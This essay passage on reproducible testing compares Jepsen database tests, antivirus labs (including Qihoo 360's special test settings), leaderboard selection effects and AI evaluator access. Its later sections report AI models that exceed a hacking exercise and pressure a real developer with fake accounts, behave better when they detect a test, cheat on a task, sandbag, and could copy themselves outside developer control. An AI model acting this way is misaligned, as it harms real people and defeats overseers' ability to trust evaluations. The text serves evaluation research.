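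YugabyteDB, another distributed database, shows how much these choices matter. Its makers wrote their own Jepsen tests and ran them in a loop. In *Jepsen Testing on YugabyteDB*, co-founder Ranganathan reported that the company had fixed some problems the tests exposed and that the current tests found no correctness failures. He also cautioned that Jepsen's framework is "only as good as the test suites designed to run on top".

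The company then hired Kingsbury, who improved its tests, wrote new ones and combined several faults at once. *YugaByte DB 1.1.9* (Kingsbury, 2019) reported three safety problems. In one test, clients moved money between simulated bank accounts. The total should have stayed at $100, but it fell to $95 and later rose as high as $154, even though nothing was wrong with the network. Another problem occasionally caused the database to lose confirmed data when the network broke several times. Kingsbury also noticed that the company's website described its interface for SQL, the standard language for querying databases, as "Jepsen test suite verified", although the company's tests had only covered a different interface.

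Yugabyte fixed all three problems and withdrew the claim about SQL. Ranganathan added in *YugabyteDB 1.2 Passes Jepsen Testing* that the company had already found and fixed the fault with the bank accounts. Its installation page still pointed to the old version, so Kingsbury tested that one. Any new customer would presumably have received the same version.

The announcement said that YugabyteDB "formally passes" the tests. Kingsbury had also written "passes", but only for a list of specific properties and only if the nodes' clocks agreed closely. He had added that his tests were less complete than those for similar products, because the interface allowed only a few kinds of transaction. Later in 2019 he examined the SQL interface. *YugaByte DB 1.3.1* (Kingsbury, 2019) reported two safety problems, at least one of which the company had fixed. Yugabyte advertised its product as "the first database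 to pass Jepsen twice".

The database company PingCAP chose a similar headline, *TiDB Passes Jepsen Test for Snapshot Isolation and Single Key Linearizability*. According to Jepsen, TiDB had violated snapshot isolation by default, and PingCAP changed the default settings in a later version. The headline was fair to the new version but could easily have misled someone still running the old one. Readers can learn little from a claim that a database passed Jepsen unless they know the version, the settings and the list of tests.

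ArcadeDB's developers have been more open than most about the limits of their tests. They announced that their database had passed all 34 of its Jepsen runs, but they also say that they designed and ran the tests themselves and that Jepsen neither reviewed nor certified them. They published all the code, invited Kingsbury to "tear it apart" and listed what they had left out, including long runs, disk corruption and nodes located far apart.

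The 34 runs lasted at most 90 seconds each, or 51 minutes in total, which is a short time for finding rare faults. In MongoDB 4.2.6, Kingsbury saw pairs of transactions read each other's changes only about a dozen times in a day of testing, or roughly once every two hours. ArcadeDB also set the checker to ignore this kind of error, because the way its test program read data could produce false alarms. The explanation is plausible, but rewriting the test program would have been better. Readers can make this criticism because ArcadeDB disclosed both the exclusion and the code.

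ArcadeDB says that in a later release, 26.7.1, cluster nodes whose data have diverged from the rest repair themselves, and a component that used to halt now degrades gracefully. The clusters therefore still needed work, but this doesn't contradict the 34 passes, which came from particular tests of an earlier version.

### When testers cannot publish everything

Laboratories that test antivirus software can't follow Jepsen's example completely, because their tests depend on live malware. If they published the malware, criminals could use it. Vendors could also add the published files to their lists of known threats and score perfectly the next time, without getting better at stopping new ones.

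Laboratories usually publish their methods and scores, and give vendors the samples that their products missed, or enough information to identify them. A vendor can then dispute a sample by arguing that the file doesn't run, that it is annoying rather than malicious, or that the tester set up the product incorrectly. The laboratory examines the evidence and decides whether the miss should count.

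This gives someone with technical knowledge a chance to catch the laboratory's mistakes, but it is biased, because a vendor has good reason to challenge a faulty sample that its product missed but not one that its product "detected". A laboratory that removes a sample after a complaint should remove it from every vendor's results. Otherwise the vendors that complain most will gain an advantage. The public still can't repeat the test, so readers have to trust the laboratory and hope that vendors would protest if it were careless.

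AI evaluators often face the same difficulty. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs questions about the hard steps and a way to recognise good answers. A complete record of a successful test could serve as instructions, so evaluators can safely publish less of a test as it gets closer to the real danger.

Even harmless questions can lose their value once they are public. AI companies train models on text from the internet, which can include published test questions and sometimes their answers. A model may then score well because it has memorised them, a problem known as contamination. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems than on the public ones, although the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Some evaluators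 put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training data, but this only works if developers look for the string and nobody copies the questions without it.

Database tests mostly avoid this problem. Jepsen generates new random operations for every run, so a vendor can't memorise the right answers. The most obvious way for a vendor to do better in a published Jepsen test is to fix the database.

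### Why AI results are hard to reproduce

Jepsen's tests never run exactly the same way twice, and AI models also vary. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators can often reduce this randomness, but small differences may remain because of how the developer's computers round numbers when they process many requests together. When the model is working as an agent, a small difference in an early step can change every later step.

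Claims about AI tend to be probabilistic, so someone who repeats a test should look for a similar failure rate rather than the same failures. They can only do this if the original evaluator published how many attempts they made and how many failed. If the evaluator published only one alarming conversation, others have little to compare their results with.

The model may also have changed. Anyone who wants to repeat Kingsbury's MongoDB test can ask for version 4.2.6. But when a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can replace it, alter the instructions and filters around it, or withdraw it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave only a few days' notice that it would shut off access to Codex, a programming model that many published papers had used. After complaints, it let researchers keep using the model. An outside evaluator can ask for a fixed version with a date in its name, but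 usually can't keep a copy.

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers between March and June. They had released their test data, so Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could look at the questions, and noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, whatever the number. Nobody could have worked out from the scores alone that the model's usual answer had changed, and that there was little evidence it had lost an ability.

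### What AI evaluators can share

Evaluators can share their software even when they have to keep their questions secret. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations. An Inspect test specifies the questions or tasks, the instructions and tools the model gets, and the rules for scoring. Inspect records each run. Another evaluator can examine the method, run it on another model, or replace secret questions with different ones.

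Inspect makes tests easier to repeat, much as Jepsen's library does, and it can be misused in the same way. A developer could run a few easy tests with respected software and advertise the scores. Readers should ask who chose the tasks, how many attempts the model had and what the developer left out.

Private test sets help against contamination. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a programme that uses blind data, meaning test material that the developers have not seen. But questions are hard to keep secret, because testing a model through an API sends them to the developer's computers. The developer could then keep them and train on them, unless it has agreed not to. Evaluators avoid this problem if they can run the model elsewhere. Otherwise, it is safest to assume that questions are fully private only the first time they are used.

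AI evaluators can only partly copy the antivirus laboratories' practice of showing vendors the samples they missed. When an antivirus company learns to block a missed sample, its customers gain some protection because the malware is real. If an AI developer trains its model to answer the test questions it failed, the model may still fail on other questions. An evaluator who shares the failed questions should therefore have new ones ready for the next test.

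A second evaluator can also check a secret test by repeating it, without publishing anything. The first evaluator can publish a hash of the questions before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. An auditor who later sees the questions can use the hash to confirm that they are the original ones. The hash doesn't show whether the questions were good, so the second evaluator is still useful.

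An international network of government AI institutes issued guidance in 2026 on what evaluators should share and withhold. Evaluators could sensibly withhold dangerous details and questions meant for future use, but publish the exact model version, its settings and tools, the scoring rules, and the number of runs and failures. Those facts seldom help an attacker, and without them even a trusted second evaluator could not repeat the work.

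### How many runs a rare failure needs

The number of runs matters most when an evaluator reports no failures. If a model fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time therefore has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of getting through 300 runs without a failure. So after 300 runs without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

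Under statisticians' rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Small reductions in the limit soon require many more runs.

| Runs with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 34 | 8.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

ArcadeDB passed 34 runs. Even if all of them had repeated the same test, they would not have ruled out a fault that appears in one run out of 13. If each run of an AI agent costs $5, showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would cost about $150,000. If people used the agent a million times a day, a failure rate just under that limit would still mean almost 100 failures a day.

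Two careful evaluators can also get different results by chance. A model that fails on average once in 200 runs has about a 22% chance of getting through 300 runs without failing. If one evaluator reports no failures and another reports two, neither has necessarily made a mistake. They should combine their results if they used the same model and method, which is another reason to publish the counts.

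All these figures rest on assumptions that may not hold:

- The runs are independent. If an evaluator asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model always answers a given question in the same way, there are really only 30 runs, and the limit is nearly 10% instead of 1%.
- The failure rate stays the same throughout, so the developer must not change the model or its filters during the test.
- The scoring catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the true limit is about twice as high.
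- The test cases resemble real use. Thirty thousand polite requests reveal very little about what a determined attacker could achieve, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

More runs solve none of these problems. An evaluator about to pay for another 27,000 would often do better to spend some of the money on different questions or on having a second person check the scores.

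## Testing the product that customers get

Running a test thousands of times doesn't help buyers if the vendor supplied a special version of the product for it. Antivirus laboratories have struggled with this problem for years, because changing one setting can greatly alter a product's score. AI evaluators have the same problem, and an unchanged model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

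### How a laboratory tests protection

AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes a test of how well security products protect people who browse the web. The laboratory installs the products on identical Windows computers and connects them to the internet, because many products consult their vendors' servers before deciding whether a file is dangerous. It checks every month that it has the latest major version of each product, and it installs the newest updates before every attack. It leaves consumer products on their default settings, which many home users never change. In tests for companies, it allows other settings and lists them in the report.

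The attacks have to be recent, since a product that blocks last year's malware may miss today's. AV-Comparatives runs a program that continuously searches the web for malicious pages, and its staff also look for them by hand. If they don't find enough in a day, outside researchers supply more. Some pages exploit a flaw in the computer's software, and the rest lead straight to a malicious file, as a link in a spam email might.

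The laboratory opens the same malicious address on all the computers at once. If a product asks the user what to do, the laboratory always chooses to let the program run. It then waits several minutes, because some products recognise malware only by what it does. The laboratory's own monitoring software records changes to files, running programs and network traffic, so the result doesn't depend on what the product reports. If the computer stays clean, the product passes. If the malware gets through only because the user allowed it, the laboratory records the result as "user-dependent". It then resets the computers for the next attack.

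A product that blocked everything would score 100% and be useless, so laboratories also count false alarms. AV-Comparatives visits about 1,000 popular websites and installs about 100 popular programs, and counts any that the product blocks. No product is immune to false alarms, according to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026). The laboratory gives a lower award to products that raise too many.

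SE Labs chooses its attacks somewhat differently. According to *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), a notice on the website of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, SE Labs combined threats live on the internet with targeted attacks that used well-established techniques. A product could therefore do well at one laboratory and worse at the other even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

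### What 400 attacks can show

AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) tested 20 products against 400 attacks, and seven products received the highest award. In a forum discussion of the results, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, users compared two well-known products. Microsoft Defender had blocked 99% of the attacks with no false alarms, and ESET's product had blocked 98.5% with two. Microsoft received the highest award and ESET did not, although Defender missed only two fewer attacks, four compared with six.

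Even a slightly larger gap may mean little. Suppose product A misses two of 400 attacks and product B misses six, and no attack gets past both.

| | B blocked the attack | B missed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A blocked the attack | 392 | 6 |
| A missed the attack | 2 | 0 |

The 392 attacks that both products blocked don't help to rank them, so only the other eight matter. If the products were equally good, each of those eight misses would be as likely to belong to A as to B, and the misses could be divided between them in 256 equally likely ways. In 37 of these A has two misses or fewer, and in another 37 B does. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to two is therefore 74/256, or about 0.29. Statisticians call this calculation an exact paired test, and they usually want a probability below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established.

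The vendor of product A could still truthfully advertise that its rival missed three times as many attacks. A may be better, but 400 attacks are too few to tell. With 1,200 attacks and the same miss rates, A would miss six and B 18, and the probability of a gap at least that large between equally good products would fall to about 0.02. For Microsoft and ESET, the probability is at least 0.5, no matter how many attacks both missed.

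AV-Comparatives knows about this problem and sorts products into clusters. It considers products in the same cluster equally effective, provided they raise fewer false alarms than the industry average. This is better than ranking products by tenths of a percent, but any boundary between clusters can separate two products with nearly the same score, as happened with Microsoft and ESET.

The paired test and the rule of three both assume that the cases are independent, but malicious pages from the same criminal campaign may not be.

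Perfect scores need similar care. Emsisoft, a security vendor, announced that its product had blocked all 360 threats in a May 2026 test by another laboratory, AVLab. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with missing up to 0.8% of similar attacks.

### Qihoo 360's special settings

On 30 April 2015, the testing laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of cheating. Qihoo's antivirus product contained four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One, QVM, was Qihoo's own, and another came from Bitdefender. According to the laboratories' joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every copy that Qihoo had submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine on by default and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could determine, users in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings.

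Those users probably had a worse product. The laboratories said their data pointed to "a considerably lower level of protection and a higher likelihood of false positives", as quoted in The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). They withdrew all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

The laboratories had obtained the software from Qihoo because it was hard to get outside China. Computerworld Australia's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* reports that the laboratories had to ask several times about the engines from other companies before they got confirmation that the settings differed. Testing the default settings, normally a sensible precaution, had not protected them, because Qihoo had changed the defaults. Downloading the product from Qihoo's website might not have helped either, because some of the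 copies with the special settings were on pages that appeared to be public.

Qihoo denied supplying a different version and withdrew from the three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. The two sides may have disagreed partly about what "version" means, since two copies of the same program can have different default settings, though the distinction between a different program and different settings hardly matters to a buyer.

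BetaNews' *Antivirus tool stripped of awards after cheating* (2015) reported that the laboratories responded by calling for greater transparency, so that consumers would know what they were getting. One remedy is to name a product's engines beside its score. By August 2015, AV-TEST was listing a Qihoo product with its engines in brackets. In October 2017 it listed the same release of Qihoo's software twice, as AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* shows. The product scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine, but scored 4 and earned a certificate with engines from Avira and Bitdefender. A buyer who saw only the second result would have greatly overestimated the protection that the default settings provided.

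### Choosing the best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models.

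"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that the arena let some developers test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the three months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten in the same period. Academic laboratories had none, perhaps because nobody had told them that private testing was available.

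This gives developers an advantage even if all the variants are equally good. Scores contain random error because they depend on which visitors vote and what they ask. A developer that publishes only its highest score will therefore tend to publish one with a large upward error.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points too high |
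| 5 | 12 points too high |
| 10 | 15 points too high |
| 27 | 20 points too high |

A 20-point lead would mean winning only about 53% of votes, but it can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 10. They also submitted two variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

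In practice variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's higher score is real. A developer that tests 27 variants and releases the one with the highest score has probably improved its product. But the published score will still be too high on average unless the arena scores that variant again with new votes.

Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture containing 70% arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a test with similar questions, compared with 23.5% when the mixture contained none. The arena data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks. A developer could therefore rise on the leaderboard without making its product much better for customers.

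Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticised, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They accepted that private testing has good uses, such as trying out a model before its release. They wanted the arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants, perhaps three at a time.

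The paper also warned that the version on the leaderboard might not be the one available to the public, which is close to what Qihoo did. Meta had ranked near the top of the arena with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters. The arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it tightened its rules.

### When the tested version should be different

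An AI evaluator sometimes has a good reason to test a version of a model that most customers can't get. Developers add safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking. An evaluator may need to switch these filters off to find out what an attacker could do by getting around them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in 2026 when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer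 to approve malicious code.

This result is important evidence about the model, but nine out of 43 is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour, because most customers use a model with the safeguards on and few ask it to break into networks. Evaluators can avoid confusion by stating which safeguards were off and, if they have time, running the same tasks with them on.

### Models that recognise a test

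Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Ordinary software has only a loose parallel. In 2015 testers found that the Chinese company Tencent had tuned its antivirus product to do better in performance tests, as Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results* reported. The same year, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. In both cases people deliberately adapted the product to the test, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests during its general training without anyone planning it.

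The signs are often easy to spot, such as a company with an invented name or a password left in an open file. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from tests, because a deceptive model could behave well during the evaluation and differently afterwards. Apollo also expected the problem to become harder to detect as models improve.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Any good behavior in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. There were also few cases without this suspicion to compare them with.

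But the figure doesn't show whether the model was sure it was in a test, whether its suspicion changed what it did, or how often it has the same thought while doing real work. If the model considered the possibility in 90% of real jobs too, its suspicions would hardly distinguish tests from real work. If it did so in only 5%, it could tell them apart quite well, and evaluators would have much more reason to worry. A tester who wants to measure evaluation awareness therefore needs to count the model's false alarms, much as an antivirus laboratory does.

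Anthropic made a narrower measurement, using signals inside Mythos 5.2. It found that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of its test conversations. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The blogger cheema discussed these numbers in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and complained that Anthropic had barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. On this view, consistent behaviour matters most for safety, so a model that noticed every test but behaved the same everywhere would cause evaluators no difficulty.

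In November 2026, peralice (2026) measured the change in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, that gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice called the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task with an unusually blunt hint. Still, anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence would have underestimated its rate of cheating on this task by a factor of almost five.

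Evaluation awareness also makes progress hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested on situations like the hacking incident. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, and evaluators can't tell which from the improved scores alone.

Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects it is being tested. The people attacked in the hacking incident were real, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers recreated the incident in simulations. In these, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues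 recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Checking that the results apply to customers

A tester can do several things to make it more likely that the results hold for the product in use:

- Buy the product anonymously. A laboratory can ask someone in the vendor's main market to download it through an ordinary account. Because Qihoo's special settings also appeared on seemingly public pages, it is safer to get copies from more than one place. An AI evaluator can open a normal paid account, although a developer may still recognise unusual requests.
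- Compare the tested version with the one on sale. For installed software, this means comparing the files and the settings, including any that the vendor's servers change later. For an AI model that runs on the developer's computers, the evaluator can send the same questions to both versions many times and compare the rates of different answers. It should also ask the developer to state in writing which checkpoint, instructions and safeguards each version uses.
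- Test again after release, with new cases. This reveals later changes to the product. It also removes the error that comes from picking the best of many scores, as long as the tester doesn't combine the new results with the old.
- Vary the setting. An evaluator can run the same task with and without signs of a test, such as invented names or an explicit announcement. If the model behaves differently, its score in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Similar behaviour is reassuring only if the model had not already recognised both versions as tests. Tasks copied closely from real work make that less likely, and so do records of what the model did when it was actually working for customers.

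## Getting access to the product, with or without permission

An independent tester can often get a product the way any customer does, by buying or downloading it. The vendor doesn't have to agree and may not know. But customers usually have to accept a licence, and many database vendors have used theirs to stop people publishing test results. AI developers can also cut off a tester's access, because most of their best models run only on their own computers.

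### The origin of the DeWitt clause

In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, developed one of the first parallel databases, which divide their work among several processors. To see how well it performed, he, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill created the Wisconsin Benchmark, a set of standard queries for timing databases. They also ran the benchmark on several products and published the results, which showed that Oracle's database was very slow.

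Twenty years later, DeWitt recalled in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) that Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, had phoned the chair of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy". The university had no intention of doing so. Soon afterwards, DeWitt said, "everybody" added a clause forbidding users to publish such figures. He said IBM still had no such clause, which he thought spoke well of the company.

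People who retell the story often say that Oracle wrote the first DeWitt clause on Ellison's orders. This may be true, but DeWitt did not say so in the interview. He described an angry telephone call and then a change across the industry, without naming the company that started the change. He presumably heard about the call from his department chair, since Ellison had not called him.

The clause eventually affected DeWitt's own research. In 2009 he and six colleagues compared several systems for analysing large amounts of data, and identified one of them, a database from a major vendor, only as "DBMS-X". Database researchers often hide product names because of licence terms. Other scientists can still learn from such results, but a buyer can't use them to choose a product.

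Dyck, who tested databases for the magazine eWEEK, complained that vendors' threats had prevented open discussion and made faults harder to find and fix.

### Bans, vetoes and counter-tests

Licences restrict testers to different degrees:

- Some forbid publication altogether, or forbid competitors to test the product at all.
- Many allow publication with the vendor's written consent. Oracle and Microsoft have both used such terms for their databases.
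- Others allow anyone to publish who also discloses the complete method. A tester who sells a competing product must usually let the vendor test that product and publish the results in return. IBM and Amazon have used terms of this kind.

Requiring a vendor's consent to publish test results can mislead buyers more than banning publication completely. Suppose ten competent testers compare two equally fast databases, and by chance each database wins five times. If one vendor consents only to the results it likes, buyers will see five tests, all won by that vendor's product. Under a complete ban, they would see no results but would at least know they had no evidence.

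Vendors have a reasonable complaint about bad tests. A rival can easily make a database look slow by choosing poor settings, and most readers won't notice. Requiring testers to publish their methods largely solves this problem without giving vendors a veto, because a vendor's engineers can find the bad settings and point them out.

In 2021, Databricks and Snowflake, which sell systems for analysing large amounts of data, both removed their bans on publishing test results during a public argument about which was faster. Databricks' ban had become awkward because the company was publicising comparisons with Snowflake. It replaced the ban with a right to test the products of any competitor that published results about Databricks. This doesn't affect universities or magazines, which have no competing products.

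### Whether a ban would stand up in court

Network Associates, the American company that sold McAfee antivirus products, told customers they could not publish reviews without its consent. When the magazine Network World published an unfavourable review of the company's firewall in 1999, the company cited the ban and demanded a retraction. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company in 2002 and won the following year.

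The court objected mainly to how Network Associates had presented the ban. The company had listed it among "rules and regulations", which could make customers believe the law forbade them to publish reviews. The decision did not invalidate every DeWitt clause, and a vendor that stated the same ban plainly in its licence could argue that its case was different.

Since 2016 a US law has also voided standard-contract terms that forbid customers from reviewing what they buy. The law counts a "performance assessment" as a review, which might cover benchmarks. But it applies only to contracts that the customer had no real chance to negotiate, so it may not protect a company that negotiated its licence.

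A clause that would fail in court can still deter testers, because even those who expect to win have to pay a lawyer first. The University of Wisconsin supported DeWitt, but a freelance tester can't count on anyone's support. Licence terms were also part of the dispute when the security vendor CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in 2017.

### Testing AI models without asking

Rules on how customers may use a model hinder AI evaluators more than DeWitt clauses do. People publish test scores for AI models every day, but someone who wants to know whether a model will help write malware has to ask it for malware. That request looks just like a criminal's and usually breaks the developer's terms. If the developer notices, it can close the account and end the test. MongoDB could not have ended Kingsbury's tests this way, because he ran copies of its database on his own machines.

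In January 2024, Reid Southen, an artist who works on films, and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from famous films. Midjourney had banned Southen during their investigation. He opened two more accounts, and the company banned those as well.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research. AI developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed accepted rules for reporting flaws, and not to close their accounts. To separate researchers from criminals, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for people in advance, or at least give anyone it banned a fair appeal. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

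Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws under its rules, and it extended that promise to some research on its models after seeing a draft of the proposal. Anthropic and others have offered outsiders rewards for attacking particular safeguards. These programmes are useful, but the company chooses the target, and a promise not to sue doesn't help an evaluator who loses an account halfway through a test.

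American copyright law can also hinder testing, because it restricts bypassing the technical locks on software. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office to support an exemption for testing generative AI. The office declined, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

Even if registration works perfectly, it takes away the evaluator's anonymity. The developer can tell which requests come from a tester and could treat them differently, as Qihoo did with its antivirus product. Evaluators could reduce this risk by running dangerous tests from a registered account and repeating harmless ones from an ordinary account.

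### What open weights allow

Evaluators avoid most of these problems if the developer publishes the model's weights. They can then test the model without sending secret questions to its developer, and keep the exact version indefinitely. They can also examine the signals inside the model or train it further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that reproducing a test may require access to the weights.

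Further training matters because criminals can do it too. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it tried training them to be dangerous in biology or hacking to estimate the worst that someone else could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside assessors reviewed this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise. The assessors' recommendations led OpenAI to change the training process. So an evaluator with the right to test a model freely may still not be able to run every test that matters.

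Evaluators can also learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model or what happened when its own staff used it. The weights are also only part of a finished product. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Solaiman pointed out that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who downloads only the model may therefore get different results from customers who buy the whole agent.

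### What each level of access can show

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, evaluators need the developer's permission to do more than an ordinary customer can. The main levels of access let them answer different questions.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | The model and safeguards that customers use | Will the product help a stranger with a cyberattack? |
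| Final checkpoint before release | A nearly finished model, sometimes without its safeguards | What could an attacker do after getting around the safeguards? |
| Raw chains of thought | The model's full written reasoning | Did the model fail a task, or fail on purpose? |
| Internal models and records | Unreleased models, training tasks and logs of agents' work | Did training reward bad behaviour, and has any occurred inside the company? |
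| Employee-like access | Internal tools and documents, and conversations with staff | Does the company notice warning signs and act on them? |

Anyone can use the public API, and an anonymous evaluator can be fairly sure of testing what customers get. But by the time a model is on the public API, customers are already using it, so a bad result comes too late to delay its release.

Access before release solves that problem. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, released in 2025, evaluators testing hacking and biology could use the model with and without its safeguards. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to keep their data, which helps evaluators protect secret questions. In some cases it provides "helpful-only" models, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one.

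The chain of thought helps explain a low score. Suppose a model answers only 40% of a set of questions about making a dangerous virus. It may not know the other answers, or it may have noticed it was being tested and held back, which evaluators call sandbagging. The score is the same either way. OpenAI reports that some assessors with direct access to the reasoning identified cases of sandbagging or scheming that might otherwise have been missed. But a model that writes nothing suspicious may still be holding back, so reading the chain of thought is a better way to expose bad behaviour than to rule it out.

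Internal records are most useful for finding rare events. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one of every 100,000 jobs. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing an attempt. If the developer's staff have given the agent ten million jobs, the records should contain about 100 attempts. Someone still has to find them, but they occurred in real work, where there were fewer signs of a test that could affect the model's behavior.

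Developers have begun to provide such access. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR used this access to assess the risk from agents that the companies were using internally. Customers could not have made this assessment by testing the products on sale.

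Later in the year, METR had a closer look at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. An outsider could compare Anthropic's released models, but could hardly tell from them how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

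Evaluators can answer some questions only by talking to staff. They can't request a document unless they know it exists, and employees often know which problems the official records leave out. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

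Outsiders can also review a developer's evidence without running the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 questions over two months. Such a reviewer can find weak arguments and missing evidence, but depends heavily on the documents and answers the developer provides.

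### Why Apollo wants evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to deal with some of the worst risks. Developers use new models internally, often long before they sell them. During that time, a model might set up a copy of itself outside the company's control or interfere with the training of its successor. Testing the final checkpoint might still reveal the tendency, but it could not prevent harm the model had already done during internal use.

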